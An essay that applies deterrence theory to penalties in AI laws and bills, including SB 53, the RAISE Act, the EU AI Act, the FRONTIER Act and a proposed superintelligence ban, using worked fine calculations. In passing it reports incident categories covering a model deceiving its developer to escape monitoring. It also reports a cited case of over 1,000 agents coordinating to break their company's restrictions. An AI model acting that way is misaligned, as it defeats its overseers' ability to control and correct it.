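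*Specific Deterrence in a Sample of Offenders Convicted of White-Collar Crimes* (Weisburd, Waring and Chayet, 1995) compared offenders who went to prison with similar offenders who did not. Prison made no clear difference to whether they were arrested again over the next ten and a half years. This result doesn't show whether the threat of prison deters people who have not served time, which matters more for a manager deciding whether to skip a precaution.

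Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined the results of 58 studies of efforts to deter corporate crime. The evidence was most encouraging where authorities used several measures together, and did not show that punishment alone reliably deters. Few companies or managers in such research face a serious prospect of prison, so the review is better evidence about regulation in general than about long sentences.

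*Deterring Corporate Crime* (Simpson and Koper, 1992) studied 38 companies charged with serious antitrust violations between 1928 and 1981. It found modest signs that companies were less likely to reoffend after Congress made these violations felonies, which allowed longer prison terms. The same law raised the maximum fines, so the study can't isolate the effect of prison. *Is Deterrence Relevant in Sentencing White-Collar Criminals?* (Henning, 2015) reviews the difficulties of deterring white-collar crime, including the ways offenders rationalize their conduct, and concludes that deterrence "still matters".

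Experiments give some reason to doubt that managers weigh the risks carefully. Coffee describes role-playing studies in which business people made riskier decisions in small groups than alone, and others in which they ignored very strong evidence that a product was dangerous. He suspected that groups become too optimistic about overcoming problems. If so, a management team may underestimate its chance of being caught, and doubling the sentence will do little to correct that mistake. However, participants in a role-playing exercise have no real prison term to fear.

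Coffee also cites research on draft evasion suggesting that the stigma of conviction is the chief deterrent for middle-class offenders. If that is true of AI executives, a short sentence, or even a conviction without prison, might provide most of the deterrence of a long sentence. The evidence is too weak to show what term would make an AI executive take a $2 billion precaution. It supports raising the chance of conviction more strongly than adding years.

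### Reasons for prison other than deterrence

Prison also prevents people from offending again while they are there, which criminologists call *incapacitation*. This can justify imprisoning someone whom no threat could deter. It is a weaker reason to imprison an AI manager, because the company can hire a replacement who has the same deadline and bonus. A court could also ban the manager from working in AI, which would cost much less than prison. Prison would make more sense for someone likely to ignore the ban and keep working in secret.

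Other people support prison as *retribution*, because they believe that a person who knowingly endangers millions of people deserves it. They might want that person imprisoned even if it deterred nobody, and might oppose a long sentence for an unlucky mistake despite its value as a deterrent.

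## Checking the penalties in AI laws and bills against the theory

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that penalizes frontier AI developers, and members of Congress have proposed several more. Four questions show how well a penalty clause fits the theory:

1. Does it punish the act or the harm?
2. What is the largest expected fine?
3. Does that exceed the gain from breaking the rule?
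4. Does it add prison before or after the fine reaches its limit?

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It punishes acts, so a developer can owe a penalty even if it has hurt nobody. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If the state penalized half of all violations, the largest expected fine would be $500,000, so the law would deter only violations that gain a company less than that. The law doesn't provide for prison, so the fourth question doesn't arise.

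How much a company gains by breaking a duty depends on the duty. If publishing a framework costs $300,000 in staff time, an expected fine of $500,000 is enough to make the company publish it. But the invented company's precaution costs $2 billion, which is 4,000 times the largest expected fine.

The expected fine also depends on what the rule requires. Skipping the $2 billion precaution violates SB 53 if the invented company's framework promises to take it. If the framework never mentions the precaution, the company can probably skip it without breaking any promise, and the expected fine is zero. A penalty for breaking promises therefore gives a company some reason to promise less.

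### Fines in New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had passed caps of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down. The higher caps would not have changed the answer to the third question for an expensive precaution, because half of $30 million is only $15 million.

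These amounts are small compared with the harms the laws cover. California's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced by Counsel Stack, covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine for one violation is a thousandth of that dollar threshold.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to use the EU's AI Act to fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models and break their obligations intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. For the most capable models, the obligations include assessing and reducing serious risks. The fine is act-based, with fault-based liability and no prison term.

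The table applies the 3 percent limit to recent revenue figures, again assuming that the authorities penalize half of all violations.

| | Yearly revenue | Largest fine | Largest expected fine | Enough to outweigh a $2 billion saving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $35 billion (2026 forecast) | $1.05 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Anthropic | $68 billion (at its latest quarterly rate) | $2.04 billion | $1.0 billion | No |
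| Meta | $201 billion (2025) | $6.03 billion | $3.0 billion | Yes |
| Alphabet | $510 billion (at its latest quarterly rate) | $15.3 billion | $7.7 billion | Yes |

A fine under this limit can outweigh a $2 billion saving only if the company's revenue exceeds $133 billion. The same omission would therefore be financially worth the risk for OpenAI but not for Meta, although either company could pay a fine many times larger.

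Turnover is a poor guide to what an AI company can pay. OpenAI's maximum fine is less than 0.1 percent of its $1.25 trillion valuation. Using the previous year's turnover also favors fast-growing companies. If a company's revenue has tripled in a year, its maximum fine is 1 percent of its current revenue.

### The FRONTIER Act

The leading federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. In early September, *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Later that month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

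Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and report serious incidents. The very largest would also have to hire a government-licensed evaluator. The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million, but each day counts as a new violation, so a violation that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million. If the authorities penalized half of all violations, the expected fine would be up to $182.5 million a year. At that rate, the invented company could skip its precaution for almost 11 years before the expected fine reached $2 billion.

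Better inspection can weaken daily fines. Suppose the fine is $1 million a day, and inspectors have a 25 percent chance of finding a violation and find it after 300 days. The expected fine is $75 million. If more inspectors raise the chance to 50 percent and find the violation after 30 days, the expected fine falls to $15 million. A large minimum fine for each violation would prevent this.

The bill also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, which could matter more than the fine. If a court orders the company to take the precaution it skipped, the company saves the $2 billion only when it isn't caught. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, skipping the precaution then saves an expected $1 billion, so the fine needed to deter the company falls from just above $4 billion to just above $2 billion. The injunction has this effect only if it comes before the catastrophe.

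The licensed evaluators would judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Polinsky and Shavell also weigh costs against benefits, but they would judge whether each precaution is worth its cost. Suppose the invented company's model would bring $50 billion of benefits and, without the precaution, $10 billion of expected harm. The company might pass without taking the precaution, even though the precaution is worth its cost. The regulator could partly fix this when it writes the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

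The strongest penalties are for violating emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that ignored the order would owe up to $10 million a day. The authorities would almost certainly notice if a company kept selling a suspended model, but secret use inside the company would be harder to detect.

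Even if a violation were certain to be discovered, a penalty of $10 million a day might not be enough to deter it. OpenAI's forecast revenue comes to about $96 million a day. Suppose a suspended model brought in a quarter of that, and running it cost half of what it brought in. The company would gain $12 million a day by ignoring the order and pay at most $10 million. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would set the maximum for defying a shutdown order at $20 million a day (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026), which would be enough in this example.

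Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who willfully violates an emergency order could also face up to 10 years in prison, a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. An executive with $50 million could pay far more than that, so prison would be used before the criminal fine had taken all the executive could pay. The daily civil penalty might make up some of the difference, because it can also apply to people who knowingly help a company break an order. Under the theory, the criminal fine should be raised as well. Prison is easier to defend here than for most safety violations, because the order has to name the model and describe the restrictions, and an honest mistake isn't a willful violation.

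Obernolte, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), argued that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers "clear rules of the road". The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this part is aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Federal fines would then largely replace the state fines, and would be larger for any violation lasting more than a few days.

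Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed an earlier, broader draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would require the government to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Such audits would find fewer omissions, so the fines would have to be larger to deter them.

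Requiring a court order does offer some protection against mistaken or politically motivated orders. Hashim thinks Anthropic has particular reason to fear such orders. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Penalties that secure information

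A fine that is too small to make a company take a precaution may still make it report what it knows. A fine for failing to report can therefore help the regulator discover other offenses. The basic theory leaves out this effect because it includes only a fine's effect on the offense it punishes.

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident don't require any harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, so developers would have to report the near misses that a regulator would most want to hear about. These are unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The last kind counts only if it shows that the risk of catastrophe has risen.

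Suppose such reports raised the chance of discovering a skipped precaution from 10 to 50 percent. A reporting rule with a $1 million fine would then add as much deterrence as evaluators inside the company, but only if another law imposed a $20 billion fine for skipping the precaution, and none of the laws and bills discussed so far does.

The third question also applies to penalties for hiding information. Suppose reporting an incident would delay a model's release and cost the company $500 million. If the company hides the incident for 200 days with a 50 percent chance of being found out, it expects to pay at most $100 million under the FRONTIER Act. It will report minor incidents, which cost it little, and hide the most serious ones. The EU avoids part of this problem by applying its 3 percent limit to companies that withhold information from the Commission or refuse to let it evaluate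 a model.

Employees could make it harder for companies to hide violations. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid companies to retaliate against people who report AI dangers or violations. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as introduced but not passed.

The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to give the government complete copies of the safety documents they redact for the public, so a regulator could see evidence that companies keep from their competitors. But someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. A careless evaluator could lose its license but would not have to pay for the harm it failed to foresee.

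### Opposite proposals on liability

Other proposals concern who pays after a disaster. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), known as SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for certain disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. This protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and had followed the protocol.

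This protection cuts the amount the invented company expects to pay for skipping its precaution from $250 million to nothing. The company would skip the $2 billion precaution either way, so in this case the bill barely weakens deterrence.

SB 3444 does more damage when a company could have paid for the harm. Suppose a $50 million precaution would eliminate a 1 in 100 chance of a $20 billion accident. If the company had a 50 percent chance of being held liable for the accident, it would expect to pay $100 million in compensation without the precaution, so it would take it. Under SB 3444 it might not, even though the precaution would prevent $200 million of expected harm.

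The conditions for protection do create their own incentive. If publishing and following a protocol frees the invented company from $250 million of expected liability, doing so is worth 500 times the largest expected fine under SB 53. But the company writes the protocol, and the bill doesn't specify how safe the model has to be. A developer with a suitable protocol can also satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The protection doesn't depend on what the agency finds, although ignoring an alarming result might count as reckless.

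OpenAI supported the bill. *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (Tech Newsday, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (PPC Land) reports that critics called it unusually permissive. The bill has not passed, and the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee in May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. Illinois lawmakers instead took up SB 315, which the Daily Herald describes as similar to the California and New York laws.

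The model bill from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, would do the opposite at almost the same level of harm. If a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, its developer would be strictly liable for all the harm. Every frontier developer involved in making the model would be liable for the full amount, so victims could collect from whichever had the money. A company that released its model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, even if someone else had modified the model.

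The Future of Life Institute argues that AI development should follow the same rule as other extremely dangerous activities, such as blasting. It adds that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the company. Removing that burden would raise the probability of liability. If that probability rose from 50 to 80 percent, the invented company's expected payment for skipping the precaution would rise from $250 million to $400 million, still only a fifth of what it saves. The model bill also includes civil penalties, but its summary doesn't list the amounts.

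Developers object that open-ended liability could slow the development of useful systems. According to Steptoe, one bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue developers for harm caused by their systems, while another, the RISE Act, would protect some developers from such lawsuits. Neither bill had advanced beyond introduction by August 2026.

### Dissolving the company

The harshest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would forbid anyone to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes the "corporate death penalty" for companies that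 break or try to evade these rules, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

The penalties are act-based, so they could apply before a catastrophe destroyed the courts. The company's penalty, however, is dissolution rather than a fine. Dissolving a company usually means ending its legal existence, selling what it owns and paying its creditors. The shareholders normally receive anything left over, though a legislature could send that to the treasury instead.

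Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion while operating, but selling its computers, buildings and other assets would leave only $300 billion after paying its debts. If the state dissolves it and the shareholders receive the $300 billion, they lose $700 billion. With a 50 percent chance of discovery, their expected loss is $350 billion, which would outweigh even a $300 billion gain from beating rivals to a new model. A fine limited to $500 billion would not outweigh that gain, because the expected fine would be only $250 billion. Shareholders can lose more from dissolution than the company could pay in a fine because the state doesn't have to collect the money they lose.

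Rivals might gain $400 billion of that money by hiring the company's staff and taking over its customers. The other $300 billion would be lost to everyone as teams broke up and customers went without services that no rival could replace. Becker's b, the cost to society for each dollar of punishment, would be 300/700, or about 0.43, which is higher than for a fine but lower than for prison.

The argument for using fines before prison therefore also applies to dissolution. An equity fine that gave the state 70 percent of the company would cost the old shareholders the same $700 billion and let the company continue its useful work.

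This is a worse alternative if most of the company's value comes from work the law forbids, since there is little reason to keep such a company together. Dissolution would also break up a team that might try again, although its members could join another company or move abroad. And if the threat of dissolution always worked, the state would never have to dissolve a company, so the cost of doing so would not matter.

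Courts make mistakes, though, and they can't easily rebuild a company. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. By the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, almost all of the firm's employees had left.

The proposed definition of superintelligence makes mistakes more likely because it includes systems that someone could easily modify to match human performance across many tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reported that, on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president said might count as artificial general intelligence. A company might not know whether its current model was illegal. It might then avoid useful work that is nowhere near superintelligence, or gamble that no prosecutor would dare to shut the company down.

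Sen. Bernie Sanders argues that companies should not make AI more advanced when they admit they are losing control of it. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. It also accuses the leading companies of failing to act on earlier promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous. Axios reports the view that such fears are a form of hype and that society should focus on AI's more ordinary effects on people. The Trump administration has argued more generally that heavy restrictions on AI could make the United States less competitive.

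As the sponsors summarize it, the prison term fails the fourth question, because they mention no personal fine. Suppose a founder worth $5 billion finds each year in prison as bad as losing $5 million. A 20-year sentence is then as bad as a $100 million fine, which the founder could pay 50 times over. The fine would deter the founder just as well and save society almost the whole cost of the sentence.

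Sanders and Casar compare their prison terms to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. People who support long sentences for that crime presumably want to stop the offender from finishing the weapon and discourage others. A fine can't stop a company from finishing an AI system, but destroying the system and banning the founder from AI work might.
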